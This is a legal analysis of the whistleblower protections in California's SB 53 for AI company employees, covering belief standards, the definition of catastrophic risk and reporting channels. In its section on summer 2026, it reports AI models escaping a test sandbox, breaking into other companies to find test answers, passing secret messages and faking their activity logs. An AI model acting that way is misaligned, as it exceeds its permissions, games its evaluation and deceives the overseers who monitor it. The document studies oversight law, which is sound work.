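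Three years later, the *Contreras* court took the traditional side, writing (as quoted by Manatt) that section 1102.5 "does not protect employees who do not believe or who unreasonably believe" that they are revealing a violation. Contreras did believe it, so the case didn't depend on the part about employees who do not believe. The wording of SB 53 gives some new support to the doubts in *Vatalaro*. A different subdivision of section 1107.1, on anonymous internal reports, applies to an employee who "believes in good faith", which shows that the legislature could require belief explicitly. Still, an employee would be unwise to rely on this argument while most decisions go the other way.

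The uncertainty matters for AI employees because many of them think in probabilities. Suppose a lawyer asks an evaluator, "Did you believe that this model would help someone cause mass casualties?" and the evaluator honestly answers, "I thought there was perhaps a one in twenty chance." That sounds like disbelief, but SB 53 protects a report of a danger that results from a *risk*, and the evaluator may be quite certain that a one in twenty risk exists. Contreras himself told the jury only that there might be a violation. Evaluators will find such questions easier to answer if they keep a note of what they thought at the time and describe it as a belief about a risk rather than a prediction.

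### The federal cases

Federal law is close to California's, except that most federal whistleblower statutes use the phrase "reasonably believes", which leaves less room for the argument in *Vatalaro*. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), two in-house lawyers said that their company had dismissed them for raising a possible fraud on shareholders in connection with a merger. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects a reasonable but mistaken belief. It also thought it pointless to demand near-proof of fraud from employees who were suggesting an investigation. This reasoning is more favorable to employees who raise questions than the instruction upheld in *Mize-Kurzman*.

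*Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011) concerned two employees of a clinical research company who reported that colleagues were falsifying records of drug trials. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in such cases, dropped its earlier requirement that a report relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the kinds of fraud that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. It also based the objective half of the test on a reasonable person in the same circumstances with the same training and experience as the employee, which suits AI evaluators well.

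*Nielsen v. AECOM Technology* (2014) shows the limits of the more lenient approach in *Sylvester*. Christian Nielsen had complained that his employer let staff mark fire-safety designs as approved when nobody had reviewed them. The federal appeals court in New York accepted the *Sylvester* approach but held that Nielsen could not reasonably have believed that the practice defrauded shareholders. His worry about fires may have been sound, but a reasonable belief has to concern the subject that the statute covers.

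The strictest of the four decisions is *Lachance v. White* (1999), in which an Air Force employee had criticized a program for education on military bases. The court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects an employee only if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. The employee's own conviction is not enough, even if colleagues share it. The court also added a strong presumption that officials do their jobs properly. Congress weakened that presumption in 2012 but kept the disinterested-observer test.

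*Lachance* does not bind California courts, but it identifies two weaknesses that a developer's lawyers would look for in an evaluator's case. The evaluator may have failed to check something easy to check, such as a colleague's rerun of the same test. The evaluator may also have relied on the team's shared worry, which adds no evidence if everyone has seen only the same weak result.

### One report under three tests

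A legislature can set roughly three standards for a whistleblower's belief. The strictest protects only employees who can prove that the violation or danger was real. A reasonable cause standard also protects employees who were wrong, as long as they had adequate grounds for their belief. A good faith standard is the most lenient and requires only that the belief be sincere.

California itself applies the strictest test to employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Section 1102.5 protects them, but in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) the Court of Appeal required such an employee to show that the activity would actually have been illegal. Under the same decision, an employee who reports needs only a reasonable belief, as the court noted in *Vatalaro*. Suppose a manager tells an evaluator to sign a summary that leaves out a bad result. An evaluator who refuses would have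 to show that signing was illegal, while one who reports the instruction would need only a reasonable belief that it was. SB 53's own chapter does not mention refusals at all, so the evaluator would be safer reporting the instruction as well as refusing.

To compare the three tests, suppose a biosecurity evaluator at a large frontier developer has two ambiguous results. In the first trial, novices who used the model wrote better plans for enhancing a pathogen than those who did not, but the groups were so small that the difference could be luck. In the second, the model gave correct instructions for nine of ten steps but got the tenth wrong. A colleague with a doctorate in virology thinks the tenth step would stop any amateur and the results are nothing to worry about. The evaluator disagrees and writes to the Attorney General. The company fires the evaluator, and six months later a much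 larger trial finds that the model gives novices no useful help.

If the law required proof, the evaluator would lose, because the best evidence about the danger would come from the larger trial, which had not been run when the evaluator had to decide whether to report. Even evaluators who later turned out to be right would have had to risk their jobs before that evidence existed.

Under the reasonable cause test, the later trial should make little difference, because a court looks at the information the evaluator had when making the report. Two weak results that suggest the same danger can reasonably worry someone, particularly when the possible harm is very large. The colleague's opinion does not settle the matter either, because the evaluator has to show only that a reasonable specialist *could* have seen a danger, even if other reasonable specialists would not have. The evaluator would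 also need some basis for thinking that the harm could reach the scale of a catastrophic risk, which published work on how the pathogen spreads might provide. The evaluator would have a good, though not certain, case.

Ignoring the colleague's reasons would damage that case. If the colleague had shown before the report that a scoring error produced both results, the evaluator would have had no grounds left for the belief. The evaluator would still meet a good-faith test if a jury accepted that the worry was sincere.

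| Change to the facts | Proof of danger | Reasonable cause | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the larger trial finds no effect | Not protected | Probably protected | Protected |
| The larger trial confirms the danger | Protected | Probably protected | Protected |
| The colleague had already shown that both results were scoring errors, but the evaluator remained convinced | Protected only if the danger proves real for some other reason | Not protected | Protected |
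| The evaluator privately agreed with the colleague but reported anyway | Protected only if the danger proves real | Unsettled: *Contreras* points to no, *Vatalaro* possibly to yes | Not protected |

The last row shows that a good-faith test can be stricter than reasonable cause. On the literal reading suggested in *Vatalaro*, reasonable cause would protect an employee who doubted the danger but thought the state should see the evidence, while a good-faith test would not.

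### Reasonableness where experts disagree

Behind the evaluator and the virologist's disagreement about two tests is a much wider one among experts about how probable the severe risks of AI are (Bommasani et al.). The Institute for Law & AI worries that because these risks are novel and probabilistic, employees will find it extremely hard to work out what harm could follow and may keep quiet.

The wider disagreement helps employees in one respect, because a developer will struggle to persuade a jury that no reasonable person could take a danger seriously if respected researchers do. But it can't fill a gap in the evidence. SB 53 requires a *specific* danger, so an employee who reports that advanced AI may one day escape human control, and cites eminent people who agree, has not connected that fear to anything the developer is doing. The employee would have a much stronger case with logs that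 show a particular model disabling its monitoring, and the eminent people would then be useful witnesses.

The developer's own documents may be the most convenient standard for judging whether a belief was reasonable. If a test result exceeds a threshold in the company's published framework, the company can hardly argue that the employee's concern was unreasonable. An employee relying on a result below the threshold has a harder case and would need to explain why the company set it too high, perhaps by citing a competitor's stricter threshold.

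Experts are held to a higher standard in their own field. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, a federal appeals court judged an accountant's complaint about her employer's accounts by the standard of someone with accounting expertise, and she lost. *Contreras* implies the same principle, since the court made allowance for a forklift driver's lack of legal training. A court will be less forgiving of a statistician who mistakes noise for a result than of a recruiter who does the same. This affects nearly everyone who uses section 1107.1, because covered employees are by definition people whose work concerns these risks.

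Covered employees are not experts in everything, though. An information-security engineer who hears about a pathogen result is a layperson in biology and could reasonably rely on what the biosecurity evaluators said about it. Most evaluators are laypeople in law, so *Contreras* should protect them if they misread a provision of SB 53. It is less clear whether it would protect an employee who misreads the definition of catastrophic risk. For example, an employee might report a large cyberattack that a human directed through a model, unaware that the definition covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. *Contreras* supports the employee, but a developer would reply that it had given its covered employees notice of their rights, and that people who manage catastrophic risk for a living should know what the term means.

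An employee's expertise can also help make a belief reasonable, because a specialist may see a danger in data that mean nothing to anyone else. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the complexity and opacity of AI models as a reason to give experts who come forward stronger protection. If courts called a belief reasonable only once experts agreed, these employees would be unprotected when their warnings were most useful, because the state is likely to hear of a danger anyway once everyone agrees about it. The law also leaves much of this judgment to employees. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that it places "a far greater moral responsibility" on employees than on companies to say what the risks are.

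### The case for good faith, and the case against

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who gave free legal advice to signatories of the Right to Warn letter, would have preferred a good-faith test, which would depend on whether the employee's belief was genuine, regardless of how strong the evidence was. In Booth's TIME article *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (2025), Lessig worries that employees won't come forward if they are unsure what the law protects. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had asked for something similar while the bill was still in the legislature. Its *Some Thoughts on SB 53* proposed protecting good-faith reports even if the risk later turned out to fall below the act's thresholds.

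The argument is strongest on timing. Employees know what they believe when they report, but they can't know whether a jury will later find their grounds reasonable. Contreras lost his job in 2020 and didn't learn until the end of 2025 that his belief had been reasonable. A lawyer can tell an evaluator that the standard is favorable, as the Institute for Law & AI does, but can't promise that a particular set of results will meet it.

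Section 1102.5 has long required reasonable cause, and Sarbanes-Oxley requires a reasonable belief, so Luskin overstates what is new in arguing that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by requiring more than a good-faith belief. SB 53 is unusual in how large a danger the employee must have reasonable cause to believe in. A good-faith test would ease that burden, because an employee who sincerely thought the threshold was met would not have to defend their estimate of the danger.

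A purely subjective test, however, can work against the employee. If the case depends on sincerity, the company's lawyers will search private messages for jokes and grudges, and ask why the report came a week after a poor performance review. "Good faith" can also refer to a person's motives, not only the honesty of their belief, and many whistleblowers have mixed motives. A personal grievance does less harm to the employee's case under section 1102.5. The *Mize-Kurzman* court accepted, as Proskauer describes it, that an employee may have several reasons for a disclosure so long as they also reasonably believe that the conduct is unlawful. An evaluator who has good documents but gets on badly with their boss may be better off with the objective test.

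Employers mainly object that lenient tests will produce weak claims. According to CalChamber's *Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee's Retaliation Claim*, Green Thumb warned in *Contreras* that protecting mistaken beliefs would invite all kinds of complaints. The court was more concerned that workers without legal training would stay silent for fear of having misunderstood the law. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* makes a related criticism, calling the act a "layoff shield" that employees facing dismissal could use to freeze the decision. This criticism concerns a separate provision, which lets a judge grant an injunction on reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken the whistleblower rules. But a good-faith test would make the shield easier to use, because an employee who expected to be laid off would need only a plausible show of concern.

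Weak reports also cause problems outside the courtroom. Officials must spend time on them, and each one may contain trade secrets or details of a dangerous capability. Bommasani and colleagues say that a reporting process has to manage concerns about both trade secrets and the misuse of information. They also suggest that policymakers might draw on the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity, but to cover more kinds of risk, not explicitly to lower the standard of belief.

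These objections would carry more weight if SB 53 protected everyone at a frontier developer. An objective test of reasonable cause is valuable when thousands of people with very different knowledge can claim protection. But the legislature had already limited protection to people in certain jobs, so it had less need to test their evidence as well.

For reports to the government, the practical difference between the two tests is probably small, provided that courts take the "could" in the objective half seriously. Few specialists will risk a career over a danger for which they have no reasonable grounds. The difference is harder to defend for internal reports. SB 53 lets covered employees at large frontier developers use the anonymous channel whenever they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but it bars retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause. The Institute for Law &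 AI points out that an employee who used the channel properly on thin evidence would have no claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company discovered who they were and punished them. Protecting good-faith reports through that channel would not expose trade secrets, because the information would stay inside the company.

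## Which dangers and violations can be reported

A covered employee may report either a violation of SB 53's transparency duties or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee has to connect a reported danger to a very large harm, but can report a violation without showing that anyone is in danger.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

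As the California Legislature defines it in section 1107 of the Labor Code, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
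- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer's work includes developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so an employee can report a danger from a model that has never been released to customers.

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". "Foreseeable" usually means that a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated the harm in broad terms. "Material" means significant enough to matter, but the act sets no probability threshold. "Materially contribute" means that the model must make a real difference to the harm but need not be its only cause.

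Three exclusions narrow the definition. The most important covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer will rely on it whenever an evaluator reports that a model explains something dangerous that is also in a textbook. The evaluator can answer that a tailored plan that corrects the user's mistakes is not in a similar form to facts scattered across fifty papers. The developer cannot rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. The other two exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

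Reports of purely financial harm may not be protected. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. If a model acting alone stole $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone, the theft would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but an employee who foresaw it would still have to show a danger to public health or safety. A court might interpret those words to cover the theft, since courts must read the act liberally. An employee could show such a danger much more easily if the risk were damage to a power station or a water system.

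### Forty-nine deaths, separate deaths and human hackers

The Institute for Law & AI points out that, under the act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths apparently cannot be reported to the government. This matters most where the harm has an upper limit, as with a chemical attack on a building that holds 49 people. Many dangers have no such limit, and an evaluator whose best guess is that an attack would harm 20 people can still report a realistic chance that it would harm hundreds. Deaths and serious injuries also seem to count together, so ten deaths and 45 serious injuries would be enough.

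The single-incident rule could exclude much larger harms. The Institute gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. If unconnected poisoners in different cities each used the same model to kill a few people over a year, the total might be far above 50, but each incident would involve only a few deaths. A pathogen that is released once and spreads for months is more plausibly one incident. Because the act does not define "incident", it is harder to say what a court would do if a faulty update made thousands of copies of a model cause small harms on the same day.

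The definition excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. If a criminal used a model to shut down hospital computers and 60 patients died, the attack would fall outside the second item on the list because a human directed it, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. If the same criminal used the model to make a chemical weapon, the danger would count, because the weapons item covers help given to humans. It is less clear whether the definition covers an attack in which a person chooses a target and leaves a group of AI agents to work on it for several days. An employee could argue that choosing the target isn't meaningful oversight of what the agents do afterwards. That argument will cover more attacks as models become able to work alone for longer.

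### A 2 percent chance of mass harm

Suppose a biosecurity evaluator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that releasing a model will lead to a mass-casualty attack within a year. The evaluator puts the chance that someone will attempt an attack with the model at 20 percent, the chance that the model will then supply help they could not get elsewhere at 50 percent, and the chance that the attack will then harm more than 50 people at 20 percent:

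0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02

The evaluator only has to believe that the risk exists, not that an attack will happen. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable specialist could estimate the risk at about 2 percent from this evidence, and whether a 2 percent risk is material. The 50 percent factor in the calculation reflects the words "materially contribute". Without it, the evaluator would be counting attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

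The belief is sometimes hard to separate from the risk. Suppose instead that the evaluator has one alarming test result and thinks it is probably a mistake. The evaluator gives the result a one in four chance of being right and thinks the chance of an attack is 8 percent if it is, which again comes to 2 percent. That estimate already accounts for the evaluator's doubts about the test, and the evaluator may be quite sure of it, even if the company's lawyer argues that someone who did not believe the test did not believe in the danger. This is still the weaker case, because the company can ask why nobody repeated the test before reporting it.

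The act sets no numerical threshold for materiality, so it is unclear whether a 2 percent risk qualifies. Courts have faced a similar problem in securities law, where companies must be truthful with investors about material events that may never happen, such as a merger. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court balanced the probability of such an event against its magnitude. If California courts did the same, a 2 percent chance of harming 10,000 people, an average of 200 casualties, should easily be material. A 2 percent chance of harming 51 people is a closer case because it averages about one casualty. But the legislature defined harm on that scale as catastrophic, and few people would dismiss a one in fifty chance of it within a year.

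The evaluator would probably have more trouble defending the figure than showing that it was high enough. Each of the three estimates needs some support, and both sides would want expert witnesses on all three. Luskin, in Tech Policy Press, argues that the act's many qualifications will make lawsuits expensive and slow, and this example supports that view.

### What makes a danger substantial and specific

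The danger that results from a catastrophic risk must also be "specific and substantial". California courts are likely to look to federal cases on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses almost the same phrase for reports by federal employees.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003, she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe in the parks and on the roads it patrolled. Her agency removed her the following year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, treated her warnings as one side of a debatable policy disagreement about budgets. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions held that it had used the wrong test, since a policy decision can also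 create a danger. The court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough:

- how likely the harm is, with no protection if it could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions";
- how soon it may happen, since a harm in the near future counts for much more than a distant one;
- how serious the consequences would be.

The court used a danger's likelihood and timing to judge how specific it is, and its consequences to judge how substantial it is. It also repeated two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency isn't doing enough to protect the environment is not.

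When the case returned in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court applied these factors to one of the chief's statements. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two patrol officers instead of the recommended four. The court held that the Act protected this statement because it identified a cause, a place and a harm that had already occurred. Her expertise in public safety also made her belief more reasonable. The Merit Systems Protection Board later ordered the agency to cancel her removal.

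An AI employee who says "this company doesn't take safety seriously" is in the same position as the critic at the Environmental Protection Agency, but one who says "the system meant to contain this model has failed twice, and we are about to test a stronger model in it" is much closer to the nuclear engineer.

The evaluator who estimated a 2 percent chance would have more difficulty meeting the first factor. A developer would argue that 2 percent is "improbable" and that the danger is therefore not specific. If courts accepted this, the chapter would protect very few reports of danger, because most catastrophes are improbable until shortly before they happen. The Senate's own example of a reactor with a bad cooling system suggests that a danger can be specific even if its probability is low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000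 per reactor per year. Even if a bad cooling system made such damage a hundred times more likely, the yearly chance would be only 1 percent, half the evaluator's figure. *Chambers* is better read as excluding dangers that depend on a chain of guesses, not every danger with a low probability.

The federal test has no casualty threshold, and an increase in traffic accidents was enough to satisfy it. Sayidali and colleagues therefore consider it much broader than SB 53's test and better suited to the uncertain risks of AI. Under SB 53, a California employee must meet a similar test and also the catastrophic threshold. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill in Congress, would use the federal phrase without the catastrophic threshold and would also cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger.

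### New York Labor Law 740

New York already applies the federal phrase to private employers. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity, policy or practice either violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before that, it protected employees only if there was an actual violation that also created such a danger. The section covers employees in every industry and job, as well as former employees and many independent contractors. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to a single person can count as a substantial and specific danger.

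The table compares the two states where the employee's belief is reasonable and the company has broken no law.

| What the employee warns of | SB 53, danger provision | New York Labor Law 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a pathogen that could infect thousands | Covered | Covered |
| Help with a chemical attack that could kill at most 49 people | Not covered | Covered |
| Hundreds of deaths in unconnected incidents | Probably not covered | Covered if the employee can describe the danger specifically |
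| A cyberattack on hospitals that a human directs | Not covered | Covered |
| A $2 billion theft by a model acting alone, with nobody hurt | Doubtful | Probably not covered |

California's threshold has some merit. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, so almost any flaw will eventually hurt someone, and a rule without a threshold could bring every argument about product quality under whistleblower law. But the requirement that a danger be specific already excludes most of those arguments. A report that a model regularly recommends a fatal dose of a common drug would probably meet New York's test, and it is hard to see why a state would want to let a company fire the employee who reported this.

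### Safety concerns that are also violations

Employees whose concerns fall below the catastrophic threshold may still be able to report a violation. SB 53's transparency duties create three main opportunities to do so, and section 1102.5 makes them available to every employee in California.

The most useful ground for a report is probably a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reviews safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. If the framework promises two independent tests before release and the company runs only one, an employee can report that without estimating any casualties.

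However, SB 53 specifies which topics the framework must cover and lets the company set its own standards. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" can hardly break that promise. It can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Before the change is published, an employee might see the company break the published version while complying with a new one that few people have read. The employee would be wrong that a violation had occurred but would have good grounds to believe it had.

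In SB 53's second month, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Outsiders can compare a company's framework only with what the company has published about a model. An employee who knows which tests and safeguards the company actually used could give the Attorney General much better evidence.

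The second reportable violation is a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or, at a large developer, about compliance with the framework. The act exempts honest statements that the company had reasonable grounds to make, so the most useful evidence will often be a document showing what the company knew when it made the claim. Redactions can also be violations, because a developer may black out parts of its published documents only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, and an employee may be the only person who could know that it was the real one.

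The third opportunity arises when a developer does not report a critical safety incident. However, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that a developer has to report only incidents that have caused actual harm, unless a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft, so an employee cannot claim that the company violated the law by not reporting it.

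The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the state about a catastrophic risk but places no general duty on the company to do the same. A company that keeps quiet about such a risk breaks the law only if it breaches a more specific duty, for example by leaving it out of a risk summary the company had to publish.

### When models under test broke into other companies

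Events in the summer of 2026 tested these definitions. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered other companies' systems.

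An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena examined the definition of that category in July and found every part of it uncertain.

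The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a very clear case of deceiving a monitor.

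The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not deception of its own staff or an attack on a real company. The public broadcaster KQED therefore read the exception too broadly in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which took it to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running.

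Finally, the behavior must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest requirement to meet, because a break-in with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the models had carried out a cyberattack without human direction and had evaded their developer's control, and the act lists both as routes to catastrophe. The faked logs make the state's conclusion look less secure than it did on 10 August.

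An employee would not have needed to resolve any of this. Suppose the company had told nobody about the break-in, and an engineer reported that it had failed to notify the state. If specialists in AI law could not say whether the incident qualified, the engineer could reasonably have believed that it did. After the official's statement, an engineer reporting a similar incident would be wise to point to something that distinguishes it from the break-in, such as evidence of deception.

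A warning before the break-in would have been harder to protect. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and told the government. Under SB 53, the danger would have been the right kind but too small. An employee who warned that the models might break into another AI company to cheat on a test would have predicted roughly what happened, but that harm falls far short of 50 casualties. To qualify, they would have needed evidence that the same models could just as easily reach, say, a hospital network. It is also unclear whether New York's law would have protected them, since stealing test answers does not obviously endanger anyone's health or safety.

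The employee might have done better to look for a violation. If the company's framework promised containment or monitoring that was not in place, any employee could have reported that before the models got out. Employees may still be the best source on whether those measures were in place, because the outside investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded. The Attorney General has since opened an investigation.

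Employees can also report violations of laws that are not specific to AI. According to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people about breaches of certain personal data. An employee in California who reasonably believes that the company has ignored one of these duties can report this under section 1102.5. But a company may have no clear duty to disclose an AI system's alarming behavior in a test if the behavior does not cause a data breach, harm consumers or affect investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

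In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, still said California needed to ensure sufficient reporting of serious incidents. Any new reporting duty would also widen whistleblower protection, because section 1102.5 covers violations of regulations as well as statutes. If developers had to report every break-in by a model under test, an employee could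 report one the company had concealed without having to estimate how many people it might have killed.

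## Reporting to American authorities

An employee who reports a danger to a manager depends on the company to act. A government agency is outside the company's control. It can compare reports from different companies and discover that two evaluators independently found the same fault in different models. It can also check a report against what the company has told the state and, if the law gives it the power, demand documents or go to court.

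SB 53 lets covered employees go to the Attorney General or "a federal authority" without telling the company first.

### From the employee to an investigator

Suppose a biosecurity evaluator wants to tell California's Attorney General that a model due for release gives novices expert-level help with a pathogen. The evaluator can write to the office or call its whistleblower hotline, which long predates SB 53. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, sets up the hotline for calls about possible violations of law and companies' breaches of fiduciary duty to shareholders, investors or employees. It does not mention dangers that break no law, so SB 53 added a provision allowing covered employees to use the hotline for those too.

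The evaluator might not realize this, because the general workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists the hotline's number only for reporting violations. The separate notice that frontier developers must give covered employees should correct that misunderstanding.

The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". That authority is obvious when the call is about unpaid taxes. A call about a model that is dangerous but legal could go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's public health department or the FBI, but none of them is responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A report that the company has violated SB 53 is easier to refer, because only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties.

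After that, the evaluator may hear nothing. Neither SB 53 nor the hotline statute sets a deadline for the review, requires an investigation or entitles the caller to a reply. A large frontier developer's anonymous internal channel, though, must give the employee monthly updates. Investigators have good reasons not to discuss an open case, but they could send an acknowledgment with a reference number without revealing anything about it. If the office doesn't respond, the evaluator can't tell whether it is investigating, has sent the report elsewhere or has failed to understand it. The ban on retaliation applies whatever the office decides.

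### Anonymity and confidentiality

SB 53 guarantees anonymity only for reports made through the company's internal channel. The hotline statute does not require callers to give their names, but it does not guarantee them anonymity either.

During the "initial review" of a hotline call, the statute requires the Attorney General and any agency that receives the referral to keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks this requirement when it writes that the external channels have no confidentiality rule. The statute does not define the initial review or extend the duty beyond it. The rule also covers only information that comes in through the hotline, so it may not apply to a letter sent to the same office.

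SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them on request. The Attorney General's yearly summary of these reports must also omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

The act protects employees less between those two points. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may forward an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the risk to the employee. The act does require the Office of Emergency Services to restrict companies' reports on internal models to staff with a specific need to know. Luskin rightly objects that employees received no comparable promise.

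California's Evidence Code partly makes up for this. It allows a public agency to withhold the identity of someone who reported a violation of law in confidence, if secrecy matters more than disclosure in the particular case. But the agency decides whether to invoke this privilege, and it may not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law.

Confidentiality rules also give little protection to an employee whose report could have come from only a few people. If three evaluators saw the pathogen result, the company will suspect those three as soon as an investigator asks for it. Investigators can make the source harder to identify by requesting all the biological test results from the past year.

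### Two offices, two sets of reports

Companies send most of their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office. If the danger is imminent, they have 24 hours to warn whichever authority suits the emergency, which could be a local police force.

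| Who reports | What they report | To whom | What SB 53 or the hotline statute requires of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Review the report |
| Large frontier developer | Summary of catastrophic risk from models in internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Restrict access to the summary |
| Covered employee | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney General or a federal authority | Attorney General: refer hotline calls |
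| Any employee | Violation of any law | Any government or law enforcement agency | Attorney General: refer hotline calls |
| Member of the public | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing; the office may review the report |

The split came late, as the bill still had the Attorney General running the system for incident reports in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. There is a case for the change, since an emergency agency can organize a response while lawyers are still gathering evidence, and a company may be franker with officials who do not bring lawsuits.

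SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not list the Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected reports. Employees might reasonably assume that they can safely raise concerns there, because the office must accept incident reports from members of the public. However, Section 1102.5 covers a report to the office only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals a violation. Suppose a model's loss of control has injured someone and the company has reported this on time. An engineer who thinks the company played down the injury may have a violation to report, but one who only wants to give the office a second account may not.

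The split also makes reports harder to compare. A developer might tell the Office of Emergency Services in its summary that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt by internal models to get around controls, while an engineer tells the Attorney General that the monitoring missed a third of them in testing. Somebody has to read both documents to notice the contradiction. SB 53 permits the two offices to share incident reports and employee reports but does not require them to, and the clause that permits sharing does not cover the companies' risk summaries. The Attorney General could demand a summary from the company, but only after realizing that it might matter.

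Employees cannot look up whether their company has reported an incident, because incident reports are exempt from the public-records law. An engineer may therefore believe that the company missed the 15-day deadline when a colleague has already filed the report. The reasonable cause standard can protect an engineer who makes this mistake. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

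### When a danger breaks no law

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaching its transparency duties, but not for releasing a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The company could therefore release the model on schedule even if the biosecurity evaluator were fully protected and convinced the Attorney General's office that the model was dangerous.

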